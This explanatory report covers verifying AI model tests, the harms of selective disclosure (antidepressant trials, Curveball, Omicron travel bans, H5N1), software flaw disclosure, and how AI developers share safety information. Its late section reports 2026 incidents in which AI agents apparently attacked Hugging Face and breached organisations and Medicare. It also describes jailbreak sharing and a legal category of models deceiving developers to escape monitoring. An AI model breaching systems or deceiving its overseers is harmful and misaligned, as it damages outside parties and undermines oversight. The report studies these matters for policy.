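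To check that the tested model is the one in use, a chip could run it in a secure enclave, a sealed area where the machine's owner can't see or change what happens. The enclave calculates a short fingerprint of the model, called a hash, and signs it. If anyone changes the model after the test, its hash will no longer match the tested model's. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls this method very close but not ready for production, and estimates that it is one to four years away. It is unclear whether existing AI chips can be made secure enough or manufacturers will need to design new ones.

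#### What has run

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype in 2025 for the paper *Attestable Audits* and used it to run standard tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 model inside an enclave. The design hides the auditor's questions from the developer and the model from the auditor. Meta had already published the model, so the experiment showed that the software worked but not that it could protect a valuable secret from a determined thief.

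A zero-knowledge proof can do a similar job without a trusted chip. The developer publishes a commitment, a code that identifies the model without revealing it, and then proves mathematically that an output came from that model. Sun, Li and Zhang reported in *zkLLM* (2024) that they could prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. At 15 minutes each, proving 1,000 runs one after another would take more than ten days. Many of today's models are far larger, so developers could probably prove only a sample of their results.

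#### What exists only as a design

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes a much broader system, which would cover the uses of a whole computing cluster rather than one test on one model. Organisations with thousands of AI chips would declare which clusters they own and what they use them for. The declarations would cover the models, training data and code, and inspectors would check the declarations with technology that keeps all three secret.

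*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes special hardware in data centres that could confirm how much computing power and data went into a model, whether the developer used certain types of data, and how the model scored on agreed tests. If the hardware recorded nearly everything a data centre did, its owner could also prove that no large banned training run had taken place there.

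Even a perfect record wouldn't prevent a developer from choosing a lenient test. A matching hash proves that the developer tested the model it sells, but the test may have been as lenient as the one in the earlier example, which passed three out of seven unsafe systems.

Cheating may also be more tempting with AI than under most arms agreements. An article in War on the Rocks applies Coe and Vaynman's argument to AI and warns that the winner of an AI race might gain a lasting monopoly. In the earlier example, if secret arming were worth 40 instead of 10, inspectors would have to catch at least 89% of cheating to deter it, but inspections would stop being safe once they caught 80%.

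These methods check only what a developer or country has declared. Glaser and Goldston called the question of warheads hidden outside the inspection system very important, but set it aside. A developer could likewise give a fully accurate account of one data centre while training a banned model in another. Inspectors would first have to find the second site, perhaps through its electricity use, its chip purchases or someone who worked there.

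## How partial disclosure misleads recipients and harms senders

An accurate report on one data centre misleads a recipient who assumes it describes all of them. Selected test results can mislead in the same way, even when every figure is true. Suppose a sender runs ten tests, whose scores are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and discloses only the best three. The expected mean of those three scores is 0.82, compared with 0.5 for all ten.

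### Results the recipient never sees

If a sender runs *n* tests and shows the best three, the expected mean of those three is 1 − 2/(*n* + 1).

| Tests run | Expected mean of the best three |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.82 |
| 20 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.98 |

A sender can therefore make a mediocre system look excellent by running more tests. But a recipient who knows the sender ran ten tests and showed the best three can correct for this. The other seven scores must all be below 0.73, so they average about 0.36, which brings the mean of all ten back to 0.5. The recipient needs only the number of tests and the rule for choosing which results to show, and neither reveals what the tests contained.

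Medicine is one of the few fields where researchers can compare what senders disclosed with what they had, because American drug companies must register trials with the regulator. Turner and colleagues (2008) examined 74 registered trials of antidepressants. The regulator considered 38 of them positive, and all but one of those were published in journals. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were never published and 11 were published in a way that made the result look positive. A doctor who read only the journals would have found that 94% of trials favoured the drugs, while the regulator considered only 51% positive.

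In Bayesian persuasion, the recipient knows which test the sender chose. But these doctors did not know how many trials existed, so they had no reason to treat a missing one as bad news.

### Curveball

Intelligence reports can mislead in a similar way when the reader doesn't know how many sources they came from. Curveball was the code name of an Iraqi chemical engineer who told German intelligence that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile factories. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*, the Germans controlled access to him and passed his information to the American Defense Intelligence Agency. The agency circulated almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001.

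In October 2002, American intelligence agencies declared with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons, relying mainly on an Iraqi informant codenamed Curveball. Secretary of State Colin Powell used Curveball's claims at the UN the following February, six weeks before the invasion. Investigators later found none of the mobile weapons factories Curveball had described. Travel records showed that he was outside Iraq in 1998, when he claimed to have been present at a fatal accident in one of them.

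#### What source protection contributed

The Germans told the Americans that Curveball would refuse to talk to them and spoke no English. An American who met him once, in May 2000, found that his English was excellent and that he seemed to have a hangover. In December 2002 the Germans again refused access, but they let the United States use his claims in public if it protected the source. They had a real reason to be cautious, because he had left family in Iraq whom the Iraqi government might kill.

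Secrecy also hid the Germans' own doubts. The head of the CIA division that dealt with them recalled a lunch in autumn 2002 at which a German representative said Curveball might be a fabricator. The representative added that his service would deny this if asked, to avoid embarrassment. When the CIA finally questioned Curveball in March 2004, he could not explain the contradictions in his story, and the agency withdrew his reports. By then the interviewers had evidence from Iraq to confront him with, so an interview in 2000 might have been less decisive.

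#### What had other causes

The Americans could have discovered some of the problems without meeting him. By 2001, satellite images showed a wall across the path he said the mobile factories used. Analysts set this aside and speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive them. The DIA never tried to check his reliability because it thought its job was only to pass on the reports.

The October 2002 assessment called Curveball "credible", meaning only that his story was technically plausible. It also cited several sources for the mobile factories. Two of the others had supplied one report each. The DIA had declared a third a fabricator in May 2002 but had not withdrawn his report, so analysts used it again.

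Mistaking one source for several can greatly change a reader's conclusion. Suppose a reader puts the chance that a weapons programme exists at 20%, and a report of the programme is four times as likely if it exists as if it doesn't. One report raises the estimate to 50%, and three independent reports raise it to 94%. If all three reports repeat one person's story, the estimate should stay near 50%.

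A presidential commission blamed the intelligence agencies in 2005. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) objected that the commission had examined only the agencies' performance, so it could not judge whether White House pressure had caused the problem. Five senior German intelligence officials told the Los Angeles Times that they had warned the Americans that Curveball never claimed to have made germ weapons or to have seen anyone else make them. The officials had their own reputations to defend, but the lunch supports their claim that they passed on doubts. Source protection made the error harder to correct, but the wall and the discredited source show that the Americans also mishandled what they already knew.

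Another mistake about Iraq shows why access to the original evidence is not enough. In late 2001 and early 2002, a foreign intelligence service sent the CIA reports of a deal for Iraq to buy 500 tons of uranium from Niger. One report included what the service called the verbatim text of the agreement, but a transcript can't show a forged signature or a faulty letterhead. The American embassy in Rome obtained copies of the documents in October 2002. One document mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", a date that fell on a Friday, but the CIA did not examine the copies for months. The International Atomic Energy Agency immediately concluded that the documents were forgeries when it received them.

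### The price of reporting an outbreak

A recipient can also harm a sender whose warning is accurate. On 25 November 2021, South Africa announced that its scientists had found a new COVID-19 variant, later named Omicron. Scientists detected it at the same time in Botswana and Hong Kong, according to the African Union. Within days, dozens of countries imposed travel bans on southern African countries. UN News' *COVID-19* quotes Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the head of the World Health Organization, as saying that Botswana and South Africa were "being penalized by others for doing the right thing".

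Suppose a country finds a new variant. If it reports the variant at once, it loses 40 from travel bans and gains 10 from foreign help, for a net loss of 30. If it stays silent, another country has a 60% chance of reporting first and suffering the bans instead. Otherwise, someone traces the variant to the silent country, which then faces the same bans without the help. Its expected loss from silence is 40% of 40, or 16, so it does better to say nothing. The rest of the world might gain 200 from an early warning, but the reporting country receives none of that gain.

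The bans also discourage countries from sequencing their viruses to look for new variants, because a country that doesn't find one can't suffer for reporting it.

The International Health Regulations, a treaty that binds more than 190 countries, address part of this problem. Countries must notify WHO within 24 hours of judging that an event may be an international emergency. WHO can also follow up on reports from others and, when there is good reason, keep their source confidential, which makes silence riskier. If the chance of someone tracing the variant rose from 40% to 75%, the country in the example would lose as much by staying silent as by reporting.

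The regulations also limit how other countries may respond. Common Dreams (2021) quotes a WHO statement that travel restrictions should be scientifically based and no more intrusive than necessary. But the regulations set no fine for countries that break this rule and no compensation for countries harmed when they do. A government that imposes a ban can reassure its voters immediately, while every country bears the loss of future warnings.

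After the travel bans, South African scientists continued to share sequences as a normal part of their research, and they reported two more lineages of Omicron in April 2022. A government that controls its laboratories more tightly might have responded to the bans by restricting what they shared.

### Who benefits from a virus sample

A country can also lose if foreign companies use its samples to make products it can't afford. Fidler (2008), in *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy*, traces a dispute that began in late 2006, when Indonesia stopped sending samples of the H5N1 bird flu virus to WHO. An Australian company had developed a vaccine from a strain Indonesia had supplied. WHO also acknowledged that others had sought patents on modified samples without the consent of the countries that provided them.

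The samples were valuable because bird flu had hit Indonesia hard, and without them WHO could not properly track how the virus was changing. Indonesia withheld them for most of 2007. It resumed some sharing that September, but *Sharing H5N1 Viruses to Stop a Global Influenza Pandemic* notes that the underlying dispute remained.

The American health secretary, Mike Leavitt, accused Indonesia of wanting royalties. An adviser to Indonesia's health minister denied this and said the country wanted poorer nations to have access to vaccines, perhaps through bulk purchases or lower prices (Taipei Times, 2008). Indonesia's own account, *Towards mutual trust, transparency and equity in virus sharing mechanism* (2008), stresses fairness and a country's sovereignty over its biological materials.

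It was unclear whether countries were legally required to share virus samples. The health regulations require countries to give WHO "public health information", but do not expressly mention biological samples. The United States argued that the duty covered samples, since WHO could not assess the danger properly without them. Others replied that "information" normally means facts and does not include virus samples. Indonesia also relied on the Convention on Biological Diversity, which gives countries control over their genetic resources. Fidler thought this comparison weak, because the convention aims to conserve such resources, while countries are trying to contain and eradicate the virus.

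#### The influenza framework

In 2011, WHO's members agreed on a compromise called the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. Countries share samples of flu viruses that might cause a pandemic, and companies that receive them promise something in return, such as a share of their vaccine production. Manufacturers that use WHO's laboratory network also pay towards preparedness. The companies' contracts are binding, although the framework is not a treaty.

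The National Academies' *Countering the Pandemic Threat Through Global Coordination on Vaccines* (2022) says the talks began to rebuild trust and the framework made it easier to share viruses in later years. The framework covers only influenza, and it has not yet faced its hardest test, which is whether companies and their governments would deliver the promised vaccines during a severe flu pandemic.

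#### The Pandemic Agreement in December 2026

WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. It would extend a similar bargain to other pathogens, but countries left the details to an annex. Rebel News' *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026), an article critical of the agreement, summarises the main promise. In a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers would give WHO access to a target of 20% of their production of relevant vaccines, drugs and tests. They would donate at least 10% of production and reserve the rest of the 20% for WHO at affordable prices.

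As of December 2026, these terms are not in force. Countries missed their May 2026 deadline and extended the talks by a year. A ninth round ended on 13 November without an agreed text, and Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) reports that three more will follow between January and March. Countries aim to have the annex ready for the World Health Assembly in May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). They cannot begin to consider ratifying the agreement until the assembly adopts the annex, according to the Hindustan Times' *WHO chief seeks early adoption of pathogen access system* (2026).

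The main dispute is over what a user must promise before seeing the data. KBIA's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026) reports that wealthy countries want scientists to have quick and easy access, while poorer ones want firm guarantees of vaccines in return. Some countries would put the data in a closed database for users who register and sign contracts with WHO. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) compares a proposal from African countries with one from the European Union. Both include binding contracts, but they differ on where to keep samples and data, and on when a user's obligations begin. In October, Ramakrishnan (2026) noted in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* that negotiators had yet to decide even which viruses to cover, including whether to exclude influenza.

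Past outbreaks offer support both for sharing pathogen data and samples and for withholding them. Chinese scientists posted the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, which helped companies develop vaccines quickly, but rich countries then bought most of the early supply. However, a country that withholds samples may soon lose its bargaining power. In 2016, Brazil's rules on access to genetic material slowed the sharing of Zika samples. According to *Application of the Nagoya Protocol to veterinary pathogens*, negotiations over access became unnecessary once the virus reached Puerto Rico, where American researchers could easily obtain it.

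Finishing the annex would not solve the problem South Africa faced. A country would receive vaccines in return for its samples, but they would not replace the income it loses when other countries stop its flights.

### When true information helps someone do harm

Even a complete report that does the sender no harm can be dangerous if the wrong person reads it. Removing details may not be enough because, as Bostrom points out, ideas can be dangerous as well as data. He adds a third kind of risk, the attention hazard, in which drawing attention to something already public makes it more dangerous. Attackers have many possible methods to choose from, and they can use a defender's list of its worst weaknesses to decide where to start. Clumsy secrecy can also draw attention. The British government's attempt to ban *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a former intelligence officer, helped make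 it a bestseller.

#### The H5N1 papers

In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin produced altered H5N1 viruses that could pass through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. That December, an American biosecurity advisory board asked *Science* and *Nature* to publish the conclusions without the details required to repeat the experiments. Researchers and health officials who needed the details would receive them privately.

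This plan required a private channel for sharing the details, and none existed. Export and freedom-of-information laws made it hard to give the details to some foreigners while keeping them from everyone else. Experts at a WHO meeting in February 2012 also saw no quick way to decide who should receive them, and favoured publishing in full after a delay. In March the board reviewed revised versions of the papers and supported publishing both in full, Kawaoka's unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. Both appeared by the end of June.

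Supporters of publication argued that laboratories could watch for the same mutations in wild viruses and that other scientists could check the work. The shortened papers would also have revealed the most important fact, that such a virus was possible. Opponents replied that nobody can take back a published method and that few countries could use knowledge of the mutations to stop an outbreak in time.

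No one has reported an attack based on the papers. But if the papers had created a 1% annual chance of a disaster, there would still be an 87% chance of fourteen years without one, so this record can't settle the dispute.

#### Openness and restriction

Bostrom cites the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that officials use access to secrets to gain status and power, and that a country's military would be stronger in the long run if it were more open. Openness also lets outsiders find mistakes, as the International Atomic Energy Agency did with the Niger documents. Bostrom notes that restrictions on information have often served special interests, and that ignorance can be more dangerous than knowledge.

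The case for restricting information is strongest when attackers can use it sooner than defenders can. A single person may be able to misuse a method for making a pathogen, while protecting the public could require years of vaccine development. Secrecy gives defenders time, but only until someone else makes the same discovery.

#### Flaws in software

Software firms face this choice constantly, and they can usually remove the danger by fixing the flaw. Under coordinated disclosure, a researcher who finds a flaw tells the maker privately and agrees not to publish it until the maker has released a fix or a deadline has passed.

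Suppose that attackers who already know of a flaw cause 1 unit of harm a day, and that the harm rises to 10 units a day if the researcher publishes the flaw before the maker repairs it.

| Researcher's choice | Days until repair | Harm per day | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish at once | 20 | 10 | 200 |
| Tell the maker and set a 90-day deadline | 60 | 1 | 60 |
| Tell the maker and set no deadline | 300 | 1 | 300 |

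If attackers are already using the flaw widely and causing 5 units of harm a day, the private warning with a deadline leads to 300 units of harm in total, and publishing at once becomes the best choice. For this reason, Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives makers 90 days to fix a flaw but only seven if attackers are already exploiting it.

Evidence on timing supports both sides of this trade-off. Arora and colleagues (2010) found that public disclosure made a software maker nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Project Zero reported that makers took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws it found in 2021, down from about 80 in 2018. Its disclosure deadline may have helped, but makers were also improving their methods.

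Bilge and Dumitraș (2012) used data from 11 million computers to study 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before the public knew of them. These attacks went on for an average of 312 days before disclosure, so secrecy did not keep users safe. After disclosure, however, the number of attacks increased as much as 100,000-fold, usually from a very low level.

Repairing a flaw can also reveal it, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) found that attacks jumped when a maker repaired a flaw that had been secret, then gradually declined. A repair protects only those who install it. Apache released one for its Struts software in March 2017, but the credit agency Equifax had not installed it everywhere when attackers broke in that May and stole the data of about 147 million people.

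Governments sometimes keep software flaws secret so that they can use them. The *Washington Post* reported in 2017 that the NSA had used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years and warned Microsoft only after learning that the agency's tool for exploiting the flaw might have been stolen. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017. In May, criminals used the stolen tool to spread the WannaCry attack, which disrupted hospitals across England. An earlier warning would have given users years to install the fix, but the NSA would have lost a source of intelligence.

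### Safeguards

#### Stating what is missing

A sender can often correct a misleading selection by describing it. For tests, the sender can state how many it ran and how it chose which to report, preferably before anyone has seen the results. For intelligence, the sender can state how many independent sources support a claim, whether the recipient's own officers have questioned them, and whether anyone has withdrawn an earlier report. After the Curveball affair, the DIA began attaching its warnings about fabricators to the original reports, so that analysts no longer had to remember them.

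If such a statement would expose a source, the sender can instead let a confidential intermediary check the number and quality of the sources. It can also say that it has withheld something to protect the source, which at least warns the recipient that the report is incomplete.

#### Compensating the honest reporter

In the outbreak example, the country loses 30 by reporting and 16 by staying silent, so it needs at least 14 in compensation to make reporting worthwhile. But a payment above 30 would let a country with no new variant profit by inventing one.

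Governments already face this problem with poultry farmers, who may hide bird flu if a report means losing their flock. Britain pays for birds that were healthy when officials culled them, but not for birds that have died of the disease, so a farmer who waits to report loses money. A fund for countries could pay more for an early report than for a late one. It would need money in advance, since governments that have just closed their borders are unlikely to offer to pay for the damage.

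#### Releasing information in stages

A researcher who finds a software flaw can first tell the maker, then the operators of essential services, and then everyone once a repair is ready. Project Zero usually waits 30 days after a repair before publishing the technical details, so that users have time to install the repair. Each stage adds people who might leak the flaw, and people told later remain exposed while others are already safe. A fixed deadline prevents the maker from extending the delay indefinitely.

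Staged release works best when someone can reduce the danger during the delay. The H5N1 dispute was harder because nobody could immunise the world against the altered viruses in a few months. If a delay won't reduce the danger, the sender must decide whether anyone should publish the details at all.

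## What AI developers tell one another and governments

AI developers also release safety information in stages. They share some findings only with rivals, report others to a government, and publish the rest or keep it to themselves.

### The Frontier Model Forum

The main private channel between rival developers is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later, and in March 2025 all six signed a voluntary agreement to share certain information about their most advanced models. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the exchange is limited to Forum members and to serious risks to national security and public safety. The agreement covers three categories of information, which differ in how much a report reveals about its sender.

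| Category | Examples | What a report may reveal about the sender |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Prompts that get past a model's safeguards (jailbreaks), or corrupted training data | Weaknesses in its own product |
| Threats | People trying to steal or tamper with a model, and their methods | Little, apart from what its defences can detect |
| Capabilities of concern | A model's ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or to act on its own | How far its research has got |

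The agreement also limits what recipients may do with a report. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, all connected with safety or security, such as testing models, detecting misuse and repairing weaknesses. For example, OpenAI could use a jailbreak shared by Anthropic to strengthen its filters, but not to make its product more attractive. If members obey this rule, a company risks less by revealing information to its rivals. But outsiders can't easily check whether members obey it, and an engineer who learns what a rival's model can now do can't forget it when planning their own company's next model.

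In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had shared information in all three categories, including collections of jailbreaks. The Forum had also used the material to write guidance and assemble test data on requests about biology and computer security that could serve either research or an attack. In May, the Forum said this sharing had led to concrete improvements at member firms.

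Outsiders have only the Forum's word for this, and the Forum depends on the industry for funding. Neither progress report gives the number of warnings, names the members that sent them or lists the flaws fixed as a result. Outsiders therefore can't tell a member that sent a hundred serious warnings from one that sent a single trivial warning. The difference can matter a great deal, since a single contributor supplied most of the indicators in the American government's automated feed in 2024. Members know more than the public, but they can't see what their rivals held back.

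The Forum could publish the total number of warnings, the number of members that sent at least one, and the typical delay between finding a flaw and sharing it. These figures would reveal no jailbreak and would be difficult to trace to a particular firm.

The Forum is also limited by its membership, which includes neither Elon Musk's SpaceXAI nor any Chinese developer. It plans to try voluntary sharing with non-member AI companies and to explore sharing with governments. For *AI Security Priorities*, more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other fields ranked possible improvements to AI security. They put better sharing of information and incidents second in importance and sixth in value for money, which suggests that few of them thought the existing channels were enough.

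### Why an outside threat is easier to report

Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) gave a rare example of what companies share through the Forum. People familiar with the matter said in April that the three companies were sharing information to detect adversarial distillation. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers. It is adversarial when the developer does this on a large scale and against the owner's terms of service. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the Forum's executive director told a House subcommittee that distillation transfers the stronger model's abilities but not its safeguards. Semafor's *US AI firms team up in bid to counter Chinese ‘distillation’* (2026) adds that the American companies fear imitations of their chatbots could threaten national security.

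Pooling information helps because each laboratory sees only part of a campaign. Suppose someone trying to copy their models sends 40,000 suspicious questions to each of three laboratories, and each laboratory investigates only when it sees more than 100,000. None would investigate on its own, but their combined count of 120,000 would pass the threshold.

The three companies also lose little by telling one another about a copier. The earlier example of two laboratories shows how much this matters. In that example, a warning that cut B's chance of an accident from 20% to 10% saved A an expected 3. If the warning is about an outside attacker, A might lose only 1 by revealing what its defences can detect, for a net gain of 2. If it is about a failure of A's own system, A might lose 2 by exposing its methods and another 4 in lawsuits and lost customers, for a net loss of 3. A would share the first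 warning whenever λ was above 0.1, but the second only if λ was above 0.6.

λ itself is probably higher for copying than for most dangers. A cheap imitation of one company's model takes customers from all three, whereas a scandal at one company may send its customers to the other two. The sharing in April therefore says little about whether the companies would tell one another about their own failures. It protected their profits as well as the public.

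### Incidents that developers disclosed in 2026

Several failures became public in 2026. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, disclosed on 16 July that its systems had come under attack on 11–13 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own AI agents had probably carried out the attack, according to its technical report on the incident. On 26 August, OpenAI and two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published detailed reports.

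On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests, beginning in April. It disclosed a fourth incident in September. OpenAI learned in August of access to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and reported it to the government on 10 September.

| Incident | Start of the interval | End of the interval | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | The attack, 11–13 July | Hugging Face's public disclosure, 16 July | 3 to 5 days |
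| Hugging Face | OpenAI traces the attack to its agents, 20 July | Detailed public reports, 26 August | 37 days |
| Anthropic's tests | The earliest breach, April | Anthropic's public disclosure, 30 July | 3 to 4 months |
| Medicare | OpenAI learns of the access, August | Its report to the government, 10 September | 10 to 40 days |

These intervals measure different things, so readers can't use them to rank the companies. The 37 days are the wait for a full account, which takes longer to prepare than a warning. The three to four months run from the first breach, and a developer can't report a breach it hasn't noticed. Only the Medicare figure measures how long a developer knew of an incident before it told a government. Even ten days is a long delay if the government could have used that time to check its systems.

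In the Hugging Face case, the victim disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI connected it with its own agents. A victim has reason to disclose an attack because its users may need to protect themselves, and it can do so without knowing who was responsible. The developer then has to expect that somebody will trace the attack, as in the example of the country that finds a new virus variant. A developer can more safely stay silent about a failure that stays inside its own laboratory, and nobody outside can count those failures.

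Anthropic's disclosure came ten days after OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack. The timing fits the unravelling argument, because once one developer has admitted such an incident, people may become suspicious of developers that have said nothing. But a well-publicised breach also leads other companies to search their own records, and Anthropic might have published what it found even without that suspicion.

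### What developers tell the American government voluntarily

Developers also brief governments without waiting for an incident. Many have voluntary arrangements with the US government, including the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to submit advanced models for review up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the order also set up a voluntary clearinghouse for AI and cybersecurity and directed agencies to develop classified tests.

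Meserole asked for guidance on when the public could obtain information that a company had given the government voluntarily. Without it, a company that briefs an agency on a dangerous ability may find the briefing in a newspaper after a freedom of information request. He also thought governments should improve existing channels instead of building new ones, because trust takes time. His organisation runs one of those channels, so he has an interest in the advice, but the slow recruitment to the government's automated feed supports his view.

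### Legal duties to report

The Forum distinguishes this kind of sharing from incident reporting, in which a company must notify an authority when a defined event occurs. The EU, California and New York have created such reporting duties for developers of the most advanced models.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A serious incident, such as a death, serious harm to health or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | A critical safety incident, of which the law lists four kinds | A safety incident, on a definition close to California's |
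| Recipient | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline | Without undue delay, which a voluntary code turns into 2 to 15 days | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred |
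| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| In force in December 2026 | Yes, since August 2025, with fines since August 2026 | Yes, since January 2026 | No, from 1 January 2027 |

Illinois has a similar measure, SB 315. In June 2026, the Office of Representative Lori Trahan (2026) listed it with the California and New York laws as one of the leading frontier safety laws. Trahan wanted to bring these laws' standards on transparency, auditing and whistleblowers to the federal level.

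#### Which incidents count

California defines a "critical safety incident" more narrowly than the term suggests. Two of the four kinds of incident require a death or injury, one after someone accesses a model's parameters without permission and the other after a developer loses control of a model. The third requires harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to escape control or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

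If a model broke into another company's computers and did $10 million of damage without injuring anyone, its developer would probably have to tell California only if the model had also deceived the developer. The European code calls for an initial report of a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. The limit is two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. If the five-day limit or New York's 72-hour limit had applied to the Medicare case, OpenAI's report would have been late.

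The effect of the 72-hour deadline depends on when the 72 hours start. Suppose a developer notices strange activity in its logs on 1 August and confirms on 25 August that its model caused a reportable incident. If the 72 hours run from the confirmation, the report is due on 28 August, almost four weeks after the first sign. A developer could then delay its report by investigating slowly, and might have nothing to report if it never investigated. The duty can therefore strengthen the incentive, described earlier, not to test.

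#### Confidentiality

California exempts incident reports from its public records law. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymous annual summary that combines the reports it has received. Keeping the summary anonymous will be hard because there are so few large developers that any detail about the model or the month could identify the source. The EU's law also requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information they receive from developers.

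A confidential report lets a government respond to an incident, but the warning reaches other developers only if the government passes it on. California's law allows the Office of Emergency Services to share reports with other state bodies and the federal government. It also requires the office to accept reports from the public, so the state may learn of an incident that the developer hasn't reported.

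#### Whether the penalties are large enough

Suppose a developer has had an incident that nobody outside has noticed, and expects to lose $5 million of business if it reports it. If the state has a 20% chance of finding out, a maximum fine of $1 million adds only $200,000 to the expected cost of staying silent. New York's maximum of $3 million for later violations would add $600,000. A developer with a turnover of €40 billion could face an EU fine of up to €1.2 billion, which would add up to €240 million at the same odds.

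The European maximum overstates the threat because regulators rarely impose it. The American figures may be too low, since customers and courts could punish a concealed incident much more severely than the state could. If so, most of the pressure to report in California comes from the chance of discovery, and the law will work better if employees and victims can come forward.

#### The Forum's objection to broad duties

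The Forum warns that broad reporting duties could reduce voluntary sharing, because companies would tell their rivals less if they had to report whatever they shared. The Forum would keep near misses and other early signs in voluntary channels, as aviation does with reports from pilots, and reserve formal reports for serious incidents. It also objects to deadlines set as if a company had already found the cause, because they lead to rushed and unreliable reports.

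The Forum's members are the companies that would have to report, so they benefit if a legislature accepts this argument. The risk is still real, but a law can reduce it without exempting near misses. It could require a company to report an incident but bar regulators from using the company's warnings to its rivals as evidence against it. The European code deals with the second complaint by asking for a short initial report, then a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident.

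In November 2026, two members of Congress proposed another way to learn from incidents without punishing the companies that describe them. Their bill, the ROOT CAUSE Act, would create a board to investigate major cyber incidents and recommend improvements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*. The board would have no power to enforce rules, its reviews would not assign civil or criminal liability, and it would investigate only after a majority of its members voted to.

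### Whether antitrust law stands in the way

Antitrust law forbids competitors to fix prices, divide up markets or otherwise agree not to compete. A company's lawyers may worry that any regular contact with rivals will look like the start of such an agreement. According to Just Security, the law is too unclear for them to let researchers directly contact colleagues at other companies about security. Employees of leading developers often say off the record that this is a main reason for the lack of collaboration.

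The lawyers' caution makes sense from their position. American antitrust law triples the damages awarded to private plaintiffs, so a 1% chance of losing a $100 million claim costs the company $3 million on average. The lawyers get no credit when shared information helps a rival avoid an accident.

Existing law protects some of this sharing. In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, said that properly designed exchanges of cyber threat information were unlikely to raise concerns. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, described earlier, removes antitrust liability for such exchanges. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft AI law would have extended the 2015 act until fiscal year 2035. But a warning that a model can help someone make a pathogen may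 not count as cyber threat information.

#### The Banks-Schiff proposal

In July 2026, US Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed an exemption in the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). The Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026) describes it as a narrow safe harbour for companies that share threat information and coordinate their defences in good faith. According to NDTV Profit, it covers loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data.

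Price-fixing, boycotts and monopolisation would stay illegal despite the exemption, according to the Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026). Companies would have to prove that the exemption covered them and give the Justice Department written notice before any coordinated action. A related amendment that Representative Bob Latta filed with the House Rules Committee in June defines the covered risks more exactly. They include substantial help with chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber weapons, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

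Supporters of the exemption, such as Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI, argue that it would deprive developers of an excuse for saying nothing (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026). This agrees with the theory of disclosure, since recipients could no longer attribute a rival's silence to cautious lawyers.

#### The case against an exemption

The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, said on 15 September that he would be "deeply suspicious" of requests for an exemption. NDTV Profit quotes him as saying that AI companies were asking for barriers to entry to protect them from challengers. The same day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company saw no need for a waiver to work with Anthropic and Google on safety. He cited airlines as companies that had long helped one another with safety.

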